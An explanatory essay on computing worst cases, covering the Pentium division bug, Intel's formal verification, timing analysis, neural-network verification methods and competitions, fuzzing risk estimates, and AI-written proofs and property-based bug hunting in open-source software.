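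The Pentium divides in much the same way as long division on paper, but in base 4. At each step it does the following:

1. Look up the next digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries, using the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor. The digit can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2.
2. Subtract that multiple of the divisor from the remainder.
3. Multiply what is left by four and repeat.

Later digits can correct a slightly wrong digit as long as the remainder never exceeds 8/3 of the divisor in size. For example, if the remainder is 2.5 times the divisor, choosing the digit 2 leaves 0.5 times the divisor. Multiplying by four then gives 2 times the divisor, which is within the limit. But five entries that should have held 2 held 0 instead. With a 0, the next remainder is 10 times the divisor, which is too large for later digits to correct.

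Errors are rare even though five of the 2,048 entries are bad, because the circuit reaches a bad entry only after its fast adder has produced an unlucky pattern several times in a row. Knowing this structure makes the errors much easier to find. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, Gwennap reports chip designer Tim Coe's estimate that divisors just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 fail about once in 200,000 divisions.

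If every table entry that the circuit can use keeps the remainder within the limit, then by induction the remainder stays within it throughout any division, no matter how likely the circuit is to reach each entry. A proof can therefore check 2,048 table entries instead of an enormous number of divisions, though the check for each entry must cover every remainder and divisor that could select it and allow for a small error that the fast adder introduces. Edelman (1996) describes a checker by Bryant that tests division tables this way, using a compact representation of logical functions, but doubts whether it would have worked directly on the Pentium.

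How the entries went missing is disputed. Intel blamed a script that failed to copy five of them into the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that suggests a mathematical mistake about where the table's boundary should lie. Robert Colwell, who led the design of a later Intel chip, recalled instead that engineers had shrunk the table because of a faulty proof, and that the testers had trusted the engineers. His account is doubtful because he believed the table came from the 486, which had no such table. Intel fixed the flaw by filling every unused entry with 2, so nobody had to work out which entries the circuit could reach. This also made the table's circuitry about a third smaller.

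Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) say Intel's focus on proofs of arithmetic began with this flaw. The clearest example is the Core i7. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe how Intel used proofs as the main check on the part of the chip that carries out calculations, and dropped the random tests normally used for most of this checking. A single instruction with two 80-bit operands has 2^160 possible inputs. Before manufacture, simulations of the whole chip ran at two or three cycles a second, so all the simulation on a large group of servers covered the equivalent of a few minutes of use.

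Their method, *symbolic simulation*, runs the circuit on symbols instead of zeros and ones. If the inputs of an AND gate are *a* and *b*, its output is the formula "*a* and *b*". The final formulas describe the circuit's output for every input, and the engineers compare them with the specification. When a formula becomes too large, the tool can replace it with "unknown", which is another form of over-approximation. Division was too complex to verify all at once, so the engineers proved it correct step by step.

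The work took about 20 person-years, and the team was roughly as large as one that relies on testing. Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, the fewest from any major part. One came from an incomplete specification, one from a proof that the team hadn't finished in time, and one from a flawed agreement between two parts of the chip, which the verified part followed correctly. According to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), such proofs had by then been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades.

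### How long can a program take?

Software that fires an airbag or steers an aircraft must finish before a deadline, so engineers need its *worst-case execution time*. Static analysis, observation and statistics can each provide a figure, and the figures can be very different.

For example, a program might read 64 neighbouring values from memory. Reading a value takes 2 cycles if it is already in the cache, a small fast memory, and 100 cycles if it isn't. Each slow read also brings the next seven values into the cache.

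Engineers who run the program repeatedly will usually measure 128 cycles, because all the values are already in the cache. Adding a 20% safety margin gives 154. But on the first run after start-up the cache is empty, so the program needs eight slow reads and 56 fast ones, which take 912 cycles.

*Static timing analysis* can derive the 912 cycles without running the program. It works out how many times each loop can repeat, calculates the longest time for each block of code from a model of the processor, and finds the slowest path through the program. The result is an upper bound if the model is right. But if another processor core shares the cache and can push values out at any moment, the analysis must count all 64 reads as slow, which gives 6,400 cycles. A designer who reserves that much time may leave the processor idle for most of it.

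Broster (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, argues that on complex processors nobody can analyse enough inputs, starting states and interference from other cores to get a bound that is both accurate and small enough to be useful. Broster, who ran a company specialising in real-time software, points to PROXIMA, a European project that deliberately randomised the hardware's low-level timing. This randomness lets engineers legitimately use statistics to calculate the probability of a missed deadline, which Broster says can be well below 10^-9 per hour.

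Suppose the hardware in the example gives each read an independent one-in-eight chance of being slow. All 64 reads could still be slow, but the probability is about 10^-58. The chance of 30 or more slow reads is below one in a billion, so fewer than one run in a billion would exceed a limit of 2,970 cycles.

| Method | Cycles | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Longest observed time | 128 | The tests include the slowest conditions |
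| Static bound, cache not shared | 912 | The processor model is right |
| Static bound, cache shared | 6,400 | The processor model is right |
| Probabilistic limit, random hardware | 2,970 | Slow reads are independent and have the stated probability |

The probabilistic limit is less than half the static bound for a shared cache, but exceeding it in one run in a billion can be too often. A program that runs 100 times a second runs 360,000 times an hour, so to keep missed deadlines below 10^-9 per hour, the probability of a miss in each run must be below about 3 × 10^-15. No one can observe such a rare event, so engineers have to calculate its probability from the hardware's design or extrapolate from measured times, and extrapolation carries the same risk as in CLEVER.

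Random hardware also leaves part of the problem unsolved, because the input still determines which path the program takes. If a rare input makes the program read 640 values instead of 64, and no test includes that input, the measurements will be accurate only for the shorter path. Engineers still have to analyse the code to find the slowest path.

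## How far can worst cases be computed for neural networks?

A trained neural network is a long but fixed calculation, so a computer can sometimes bound its worst case. The *verification problem* is to decide whether any input in a given set makes the network break a specification. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes *local robustness* as the most studied version. A network is locally robust around an input it classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a stop sign, if it gives the same class to every input within a distance ε. If ε is 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the input set usually contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.01.

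CLEVER uses randomly sampled slopes to estimate how fast the correct class's score lead over a rival class can shrink as the input changes. A verifier instead uses the network's weights to calculate a lower bound on that lead across the whole set of allowed inputs. If the bound is positive for every rival class, it proves that the network is robust on that set.

### Bounding two neurons

Each neuron computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs. In most of the networks discussed here it then applies a function called ReLU, which returns *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Weighted sums are easy to bound, so the difficulty comes from the kink at zero. If *z* has the same sign for every input in the set, the neuron behaves like a straight line there. If *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the neuron is *unstable*, and the verifier encloses the ReLU between two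 lines:

α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Suppose a network has one input *x* between −2 and 2 and two neurons, *a* = ReLU(*x*) and *b* = ReLU(*x* + 1). Its output is 2*a* − *b* + 1.2, which must always be positive. The true minimum is 0.2, at *x* = 0, so the network meets the specification. A verifier could try to prove this in three ways:

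1. **Intervals.** The smallest *a* is 0 and the largest *b* is 3, so the output is at least −1.8. This proves nothing, because *a* = 0 and *b* = 3 can't occur together.
2. **Linear bounds.** The sum inside *b* ranges from −1 to 3, so *b* ≤ 0.75*x* + 1.5. Combining this with *a* ≥ α*x* shows that the output is at least (2α − 0.75)*x* − 0.3. With α = 0 the lowest value is again −1.8, and with α = 1 it is −2.8. But α = 0.375 cancels *x* and gives −0.3, which is much closer to the truth.
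3. **Splitting a neuron.** If *x* ≥ 0, both neurons are linear and the output is *x* + 0.2. If *x* ≤ 0, then *a* = 0 and the sum inside *b* is at most 1. The upper line for *b* becomes 0.5*x* + 1, so the output is at least 0.2 − 0.5*x*. Both cases give a minimum of 0.2, which proves the property.

*CROWN* computes linear bounds and sets their slopes by a fixed rule. *α-CROWN* adjusts the slopes to improve the bounds, and *β-CROWN* adds splitting, a form of branch and bound. The verifier *α,β-CROWN* combines all three.

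In a network with many layers, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with whichever line keeps the bound valid, until only a linear function of the inputs remains. The minimum is then easy to find, because each input takes whichever end of its range lowers the result. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) works through a network with two layers of two neurons, whose true output range is −33 to 18.9. Interval bounds give −56 to 32, and CROWN gives −42 to 24.3.

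Splitting is also harder in a deep network. In the example above, the sign of *a*'s sum depends only on the sign of *x*, so the split cuts the input range in half. For a neuron deep inside a network, the condition *z* ≤ 0 can cut the input set into a shape that is hard to describe. β-CROWN avoids describing it by adding a term β*z*, with β ≥ 0, to the function being bounded. Where *z* ≤ 0, the term can only lower the function, so a lower bound on the new function also holds for the original there. Where *z* > 0, the term raises the function when β is positive, so inputs outside the case are less likely to determine the bound. The verifier searches for the β that gives the best bound.

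### Why most proofs cover small neighbourhoods

Verifying a network with *n* unstable neurons can require checking up to 2^*n* cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the work on Reluplex, an early verifier, with the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. An algorithm that could verify every ReLU network quickly would therefore also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

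The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, and asks whether all the conditions can hold at once. If inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *x*₃)

equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. (For a negated statement, 1 − *x* replaces *x*.) Adding up these expressions gives an output equal to the number of conditions only if all of them hold, and a few more neurons can rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. Deciding whether the network can reach that output therefore solves the puzzle.

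Practical networks are rarely this contrived, and the difficulty depends heavily on the size of the input set. When ε is tiny, most neurons keep the same sign across the whole set and need no splitting. As ε grows, more neurons can take either sign, and the lines used to bound each ReLU get looser.

Small neighbourhoods also make the specification easier to write. Nobody can define exactly which images show a stop sign, but most people would agree that a change of 0.01 in brightness shouldn't matter. Specifications can cover larger regions when a network has only a few physical inputs. For example, engineers can state what ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, should advise across whole ranges of its five inputs.

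A proof of robustness is certain only within the neighbourhood of one photograph, so any claim about photographs in general is still statistical. If a verifier proves robustness around each of 200 randomly chosen photographs, then by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of all photographs could still lack it, at 95% confidence.

### The 2026 competition

The main comparison of verifiers is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems in 30 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it had every year from 2021 to 2024. The tool in second place was vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in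 two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A deliberately minimal tool, which searches for counterexamples and then tries α-CROWN without splitting, came ninth.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. However, the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They count a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so an unsound tool can earn full points for a lucky guess. SobolBox, the entrant that came twelfth, sometimes reports a property as proved because it searched sampled points and found no violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

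The benchmark networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the largest, an image classifier, is used in only 18 problems. Many of the other image classifiers have between 100,000 and 4 million parameters. Language models are far larger and need separate treatment.

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks because standard tools keep all the weights and linear bounds on one graphics processor (GPU). A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of sharing the load between two GPUs.

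The first divides both the weights and the bounds, which cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. But it falls back on intervals for neurons inside the divided layers. The resulting bounds were still sound but probably useless, differing from the single-GPU bounds by up to 6 on networks labelled as having four layers and by almost 800 on one labelled as having six.

The second method divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. This left the bounds identical to the last bit and cut peak memory on wide networks by 34–39%. The method also completed a proof for an image classifier from the 2024 competition. When splitting is on, most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes, so dividing the weights alone won't allow much larger networks.

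### Steering in fog and darkness

A small ε is a poor model of bad weather. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a neighbourhood large enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could produce. In September 2026 they published proofs for a more realistic input set. They trained four small networks, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, to steer a simulated car from camera images. Two were trained only in clear conditions, and the other two also in fog, at night and in low sun.

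For each position on the road, the simulator rendered one clear image and one in bad conditions. The input set contains every blend of the two:

*x*(*s*) = clear + *s* × (bad − clear), with *s* from 0 to 1.

The strength *s* is the only unknown at each position, so CROWN can give fairly tight bounds by dividing the range of *s* into 16 pieces. Ghalan and colleagues averaged the resulting change in steering over the route and compared it with the steady error that would take the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds at 20 mph. Because the strength may differ at each position, trying ten strengths at each of the 133 positions on one road would mean testing 10^133 combinations. Their calculation took a few minutes on one GPU.

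The proofs agreed with simulated drives in all six bad-weather cases on a highway, and in four of six on a city road. In the other two cases, the car stayed in its lane but the proof failed. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of fog or darkness strengths that exceed the limit by 18% and 21%, so loose bounds did not cause the failures. The strength in these patterns changes from one position to the next so that every change pushes the steering the same way. Real weather is unlikely to do this, so the specification was stricter than a driver would need.

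Ghalan and colleagues also report two cases in which the calculated steering error was within the limit at full strength but above it at an intermediate one. They argue that the intermediate error explains why the car left its lane in both cases. But the car drove in full-strength conditions, where the calculated errors were 0.69 and 0.37 times the limit, so the steering criterion seems to miss something important. It lets errors to the left and right cancel, and it measures only how far bad weather shifts the steering from what the same network does in clear weather. A car that has drifted may also see images outside the proved set. The bound on steering is proved, but inferring from it that the car will stay in its lane relies on a simplified vehicle model and a reaction time fitted to earlier drives.

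### Test data against proof on a power grid

The most direct comparison between sampled and computed worst cases comes from electricity grids. Operators have to find cheap generator settings that meet demand without exceeding any limit. Neural networks can approximate these settings up to 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver, but their settings may exceed the limits. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) measured the worst violations in 5,000 test cases, and then used α,β-CROWN to bound the worst violation over the whole input domain, in which every load can vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

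They tested two designs. A "power network" predicts generator settings directly, while a "voltage network" predicts voltages, and formulas then calculate everything else from them. They trained each design once in the ordinary way and once with a penalty on the worst-case bound that CROWN calculates. The table shows how far generators exceed their power limits, in the industry's standard units. Grid sizes are given in buses, or connection points.

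| Design and grid size | Ordinary training: worst in tests | Ordinary training: verified bound | With penalty: worst in tests | With penalty: verified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, 57 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 0.00 | 1.31 |
| Power, 118 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 0.00 | 1.14 |
| Power, 300 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 0.00 | 16.50 |
| Power, 793 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 0.00 | 4.11 |
| Voltage, 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
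| Voltage, 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| Voltage, 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| Voltage, 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the largest violation found in testing and the verified bound. For the voltage network on the 118-bus grid, trained with the penalty, that range is narrow, from 1.48 to 2.32, so the largest violation found in testing is at least 64% as large as the true worst case. For the 793-bus voltage network with ordinary training, the range from 0.75 to 3,820 is too wide to be informative.

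Loose bounds probably account for much of that gap. Giraud and colleagues attribute the looseness to their time limits of 100 to 300 seconds and to the loose lines around each neuron. If one unit is 100 megawatts, as is customary, 3,820 units is about 29 times the nominal load of the entire grid. This only hints that the bound is loose, because a network's output doesn't have to be physically possible. Shrinking the input domain gives better evidence. The bounds for the voltage networks stayed large even when the loads could hardly vary, which Giraud and colleagues attribute to loose bounds on the formulas that follow the network.

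The tests could also have missed real violations. The test generator made loads rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.75, whereas the verified domain lets each load vary independently. A case with half the loads at their minimum and half at their maximum is in the domain but would almost never appear in 5,000 tests. Such a case matters only if it could occur on a real grid.

The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from each of these two causes. Giraud and colleagues find each bound by repeatedly running the verifier to check whether violations can exceed some threshold. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, they try a higher threshold, and they report only the final upper limit. Also reporting the worst counterexample would give a minimum for how much the tests had missed, and a dedicated search for bad inputs could raise that minimum.

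The penalty reduced the 793-bus bound from 3,820 to 4.66 while the worst test result hardly changed. The penalty rewards networks that are easier to analyse as well as safer ones, so this drop doesn't mean the network became 800 times safer. An operator can rely on the reduced bound either way. In a few cases the bound reached zero, so the 57-bus voltage network trained with the penalty, for example, can't overload any power line at any demand in the domain.

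### Tighter bounds at 99% confidence

When the proved bounds are too loose, accepting a small risk of error can give tighter ones. CROWN's linear bounds depend on the range of *z* for each neuron, which CROWN usually overestimates. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli's method, *PT-LiRPA*, estimates these ranges by running the network on random inputs from the set and recording the smallest and largest *z*. It then calculates the output bound as CROWN does. This bound is guaranteed if the ranges are right, but they are estimated from samples and could be wrong.

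The simpler version uses a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. With confidence 1 − *R*^*n*, the largest of *n* random values is at least as large as a fraction *R* of all possible values. The formula is the same as for *n* tests without failure, so covering 99.9% of inputs with 99% confidence takes 4,603 samples for one end of one neuron's range. This isn't a worst-case bound, because it doesn't limit the neuron's values on the remaining 0.1% of inputs. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues use Wilks's result in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* to map the regions where a network is probably safe.

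The stronger version aims to cover every input. It widens each range by a margin calculated from the gaps between the most extreme samples, using extreme value theory. Like CLEVER, it therefore assumes that the values approach their maximum smoothly, so a narrow spike could make the margin too small. This can happen even without a spike. In the paper's own four-neuron example, 10,000 samples plus the margin put one neuron's maximum at 19.92, but the neuron reaches 20 when both inputs are at their upper limits. The final lower bound of −34.9 was still valid, and much closer to the true −33 than CROWN's −42.

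On seven image classifiers, with 350,000 samples and a stated confidence of at least 99%, PT-LiRPA certified values of ε that were 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN's. Each figure is an average over only ten images. The gain over newer methods such as α-CROWN was smaller, at 1.4 to 1.9 times on three of the networks. This gain also disappears at higher confidence levels. On one network for handwritten digits, PT-LiRPA's bounds became looser than α-CROWN's once the confidence exceeded 99.5%.

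### A guaranteed range for the failure probability

The goal of probabilistic verification is to determine how likely a failure is under a stated input distribution. Computing this probability exactly is even harder than deciding whether any failure is possible. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues note that counting a network's violations is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. But computing a range guaranteed to contain the probability can be feasible for small networks.

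*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into boxes. CROWN proves some boxes entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and the rest remain undecided. The paper assumes that inputs follow a normal distribution, so a formula gives the probability that an input falls in each box. The failure probability is at least the total probability of the unsafe boxes, and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided boxes. Random samples help choose where to divide the space, but they don't affect the validity of this range. The range is therefore proved, provided real inputs follow the assumed distribution.

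For one ACAS Xu network, the method proved in 47 seconds that the failure probability is at most 1.53%. For another, it proved that the probability is between 0.84% and 7.6%, which means that network does sometimes fail. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the ranges were wider, with between 8% and 65% of the probability left undecided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

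Sampling can match these figures with little compute. If 1,350 random runs of the first network produced no failure, a tester could conclude that its failure probability is at most 1.53%, with only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. The networks are so small that these runs would take well under a second. A guaranteed range is more useful for probabilities so small that establishing them by sampling would take too many runs, but the figures here are far above that level.

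### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee for every small change to an input without analysing the network at all. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the correct answer for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image by a distance *r*, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. However the network behaves, the share of correct answers can't fall below

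Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. This share stays above one half, so the majority answer stays the same, for every change smaller than

*r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. An attacker who changes every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.02 moves the image about that far.

The formula for the radius is proved, but *p* must be estimated from samples. If the network answers correctly on 100,000 noisy copies, *p* is at least 0.99995 with 99% confidence, and the radius is 3.9σ. A million correct answers would increase it only to 4.4σ. The tester generates the noise, so its distribution is known exactly, unlike that of inputs in real use. The guarantee covers any change an attacker chooses within the radius, and the only statistical risk is that the estimate of *p* was too high.

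The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Relying on it requires running the network many times for each input, and a majority vote over a finite number of copies can be wrong. In Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli's comparison, smoothing certified smaller changes than PT-LiRPA on six of the seven networks. On the other, a seven-layer image classifier, it certified an average ε of 0.0063, compared with 0.0047 for PT-LiRPA and 0.0020 for CROWN.

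## What do proofs find in software that random tests missed?

Programmers usually test real software at random by *fuzzing*, running a program on a long stream of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. The tester writes a short *fuzz test* that takes any string of bytes and passes it to the program, for example to a function that opens image files. The test oracle is crude but easy to apply. A run fails if the program crashes, uses memory it shouldn't, or violates an assertion, a check that a programmer has written into the code. Google fuzzes many open-source projects continuously in a service called OSS-Fuzz.

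Most modern fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep any input that reaches a new part, and alter the kept inputs to create more. Suppose a program crashes only if a file begins with four particular bytes, and it checks them one at a time. A random file has a one in 4.29 billion chance of passing all four checks. A fuzzer that keeps partial matches can find the first byte, keep that file and move on to the second. If it alters the right position, each byte takes about 256 tries, so all four take about 1,000.

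### What a long run without a crash supports

At 1,000 inputs a second, a fuzzer tries about 600 million inputs in a week. If these were independent draws from one distribution and none caused a crash, the rule of three would put the chance of a crash at no more than five in a billion per input.

An adaptive fuzzer violates the assumption that all inputs come from a single distribution. Once it has found three of the four bytes, each try at the fourth has a one in 256 chance of crashing the program. The earlier inputs came from distributions in which a crash was far less likely, so they don't bound the chance that the next one crashes. A tester who wants a valid bound can stop the fuzzer from adapting, generate fresh inputs from the files it has kept so far, and count only those inputs. The bound then holds for inputs generated that way, but not for the files that users or attackers will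 supply.

Marcel Böhme, a software-testing researcher, has proposed estimating the *residual risk* of a fuzzing campaign, which is the chance that the next input reveals a failure when none has so far. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose each input shows one behaviour, such as the path it takes through the code, and *f*₁ is the number of behaviours that exactly one of the *n* inputs has shown. The estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is

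*f*₁/*n*.

The reason is that any of the *n* inputs could have come last. The last input would have shown something new only if no other input shared its behaviour, which is true of *f*₁/*n* of the inputs. More formally, a behaviour with probability *q* adds *q*(1 − *q*)^(*n*−1) to the expected value of *f*₁/*n*, and *q*(1 − *q*)^*n* to the chance that the next input shows something new. These are almost equal when *q* is small.

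If a million inputs take 50 paths exactly once each, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is about one in 20,000. This also limits the chance of a crash, provided any crash would count as a new behaviour. The rule of three gives a much lower limit for crashes alone, three in a million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging how much of the program's behaviour remains unseen, including failures that the oracle wouldn't detect.

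The estimate does not measure the chance of failure on paths that tests have already taken. Math.abs has two paths, one for negative numbers and one for the rest. After a few dozen random inputs, both have occurred many times and the estimate is zero, even though the smallest integer fails on the negative path.

Adaptation also biases this estimate. When a fuzzer finds a new behaviour, it generates many variants of the input that triggered it, and most of them behave the same way. The behaviour no longer counts as seen once, so *f*₁ falls. But the variants may have brought the fuzzer closer to another discovery, as each correct byte does in the example. The estimate can therefore be far too low while the fuzzer is making progress.

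### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software. The researchers kept existing fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz but replaced the random inputs with a proof about every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms of the guarantee, which covers 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries. The work on each had four steps:

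1. Compile the fuzz test and the library into machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design.
2. State a theorem: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
3. Have Claude, Anthropic's language model, write a proof in Rocq, a language for proofs that a computer can check.
4. Run Rocq's kernel, a program that accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

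A mistake by Claude in step 3 therefore only wastes time. But the theorem assumes a simplified model of the machine, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory.

There are more than 10^150,000,000 inputs under 64 MB, so the proof has to treat the input's contents and length as unknowns. A proof can use a loop invariant, while a bounded check would have to unroll the loop for every byte.

For example, suppose a program reads a file of one-byte items, reserves 256 bytes of memory for each, and stores the total size as a 32-bit number. To prove that it always reserves enough memory, we must show that 256 times the number of items is less than 2^32. This is false for 16,777,216 items or more, so the total wraps round to a smaller number and the program reserves too little memory. The failed step identifies the bug and the input that triggers it, a file of about 17 MB. Fuzzers usually generate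 short inputs because the program processes them faster. A fuzzer whose inputs never exceed 1 MB cannot find this bug, however long it runs. A proof that covered only files under 10 MB would also miss the bug, because the program handles those files correctly.

Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). They include logic errors as well as buffer overflows such as CVE-2026-56132, a security flaw in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. One of the bugs reportedly takes a rare input of about 20 MB to trigger.

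This is strong evidence that fuzzing leaves many bugs behind, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. Earlier testing by OSS-Fuzz could already have removed the bugs that fuzzers find easily. Claude might also have found some of the remaining bugs by reading the code carefully, without a proof. And the 239 fuzz tests include only those for which a proof succeeded. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and a failed attempt may mean either that the program has a bug or that the proof is too hard.

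The researchers reportedly also planted seven bugs, of which random tests missed five and the proof missed none. With only seven bugs, the 95% interval for the share that random tests miss would run from 29% to 96%, even if the bugs were typical of real ones. The proof's result needs less statistical support, because a sound proof can miss only bugs that the theorem doesn't cover.

Smith (2026) gives the size of the result in the headline, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, though a later essay by the programmer Alperen Keles puts it at a billion lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. The two ratios are not directly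 comparable, because CompCert's counts lines of source code, and one line often becomes several instructions. The length matters less than it used to, because Claude writes the proofs and the kernel checks them. The project took a few weeks, whereas Anthropic says verifying software has historically taken years of expert effort.

### Failures that don't cause a crash

Freedom from crashes is a weak specification, since a program that immediately exits satisfies it. The same project also proved the much stronger property that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for the format.

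Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of CPython, the program most people use to run Python. To check that description, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the disagreements, about 850, were all in known edge cases.

Some failures have no visible symptom. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes proofs by Google DeepMind's AI agents about the code behind Signal, a messaging app. One property the proofs address is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys today can't read yesterday's messages. Code that violates this property can run normally and deliver every message, so a fuzzer would have nothing to detect. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor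 model that people have to trust.

Writing a specification can reveal bugs before there is a proof. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean, another language for checked proofs, and state what each function always does. This forced the agents to consider cases that Python's manual barely covers, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching it. By the time the agents had finished 16% of CPython, the work had led to 418 bug reports. Most described small bugs, but about 55 described ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

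Many of the first proofs were correct but useless. One kind of theorem stated that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. When a second agent reviewed the work, fewer than half of the functions it checked passed. Andrews and Zhang now reject any proof of a theorem that a broken version of the function could also satisfy.

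Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find *logic bugs*, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. The simplest methods worked best. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for two of them on 21 bugs that programmers had already fixed. Claude found 11 by reading the code for flaws. It found 8 by *informal proof*, in which it argues that the code is correct and treats each gap in the argument as a possible bug. No software checks the argument, so even if Claude finds no gaps, the code isn't guaranteed to be correct.

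The difference between 11 and eight is too small to show which method is better. But when the researchers told Claude which invariants the code should satisfy, informal proofs found all 21. Some of that gain may come from the researchers knowing the bugs in advance. The result still suggests that the main difficulty was working out what the code was supposed to do.

### Property-based testing

A good specification also makes random tests much more powerful. In *property-based testing*, the programmer states a rule that should hold for all inputs of some kind, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. For a function that sorts lists of numbers, the rule could be that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, so the programmer doesn't need to know the right answer for each list.

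Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out such rules for itself (*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*). It reads a function's code and documentation, proposes properties, and tests them with Hypothesis, a Python tool that by default tries 100 inputs per property. The agent then reviews each result, checking whether a failure is the fault of the function or the test, and whether a passing test checked anything worthwhile. In one run it found that it had wrapped a whole test in code that suppressed every error, and when it removed that code, the test failed and revealed a bug.

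The agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 popular packages. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting. If those 50 were representative, about 550 of the 984 reports would be valid, but the reviewers selected the 50 by hand. The agent's model then scored every report, and 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid.

The team initially sent five bugs to the packages' maintainers:

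- NumPy's generator for a distribution called Wald sometimes returned negative numbers, though every value should be positive. Rounding errors caused this, and the new formula's relative error is nearly ten orders of magnitude smaller.
- A function in an Amazon package that should split a dictionary into pieces returned the first piece again and again.
- A function that should give different lists different hash codes gave every list the same one.
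- A function for displaying text omitted a closing bracket from a colour code.
- A function that calculates the date of Easter returned days other than Sunday for some years.

The maintainers of the first, second and fourth packages accepted fixes. The third fix was awaiting a decision when Maaz and colleagues wrote. The Easter report was a false alarm, because the function used the older Julian calendar, as its maintainers intended.

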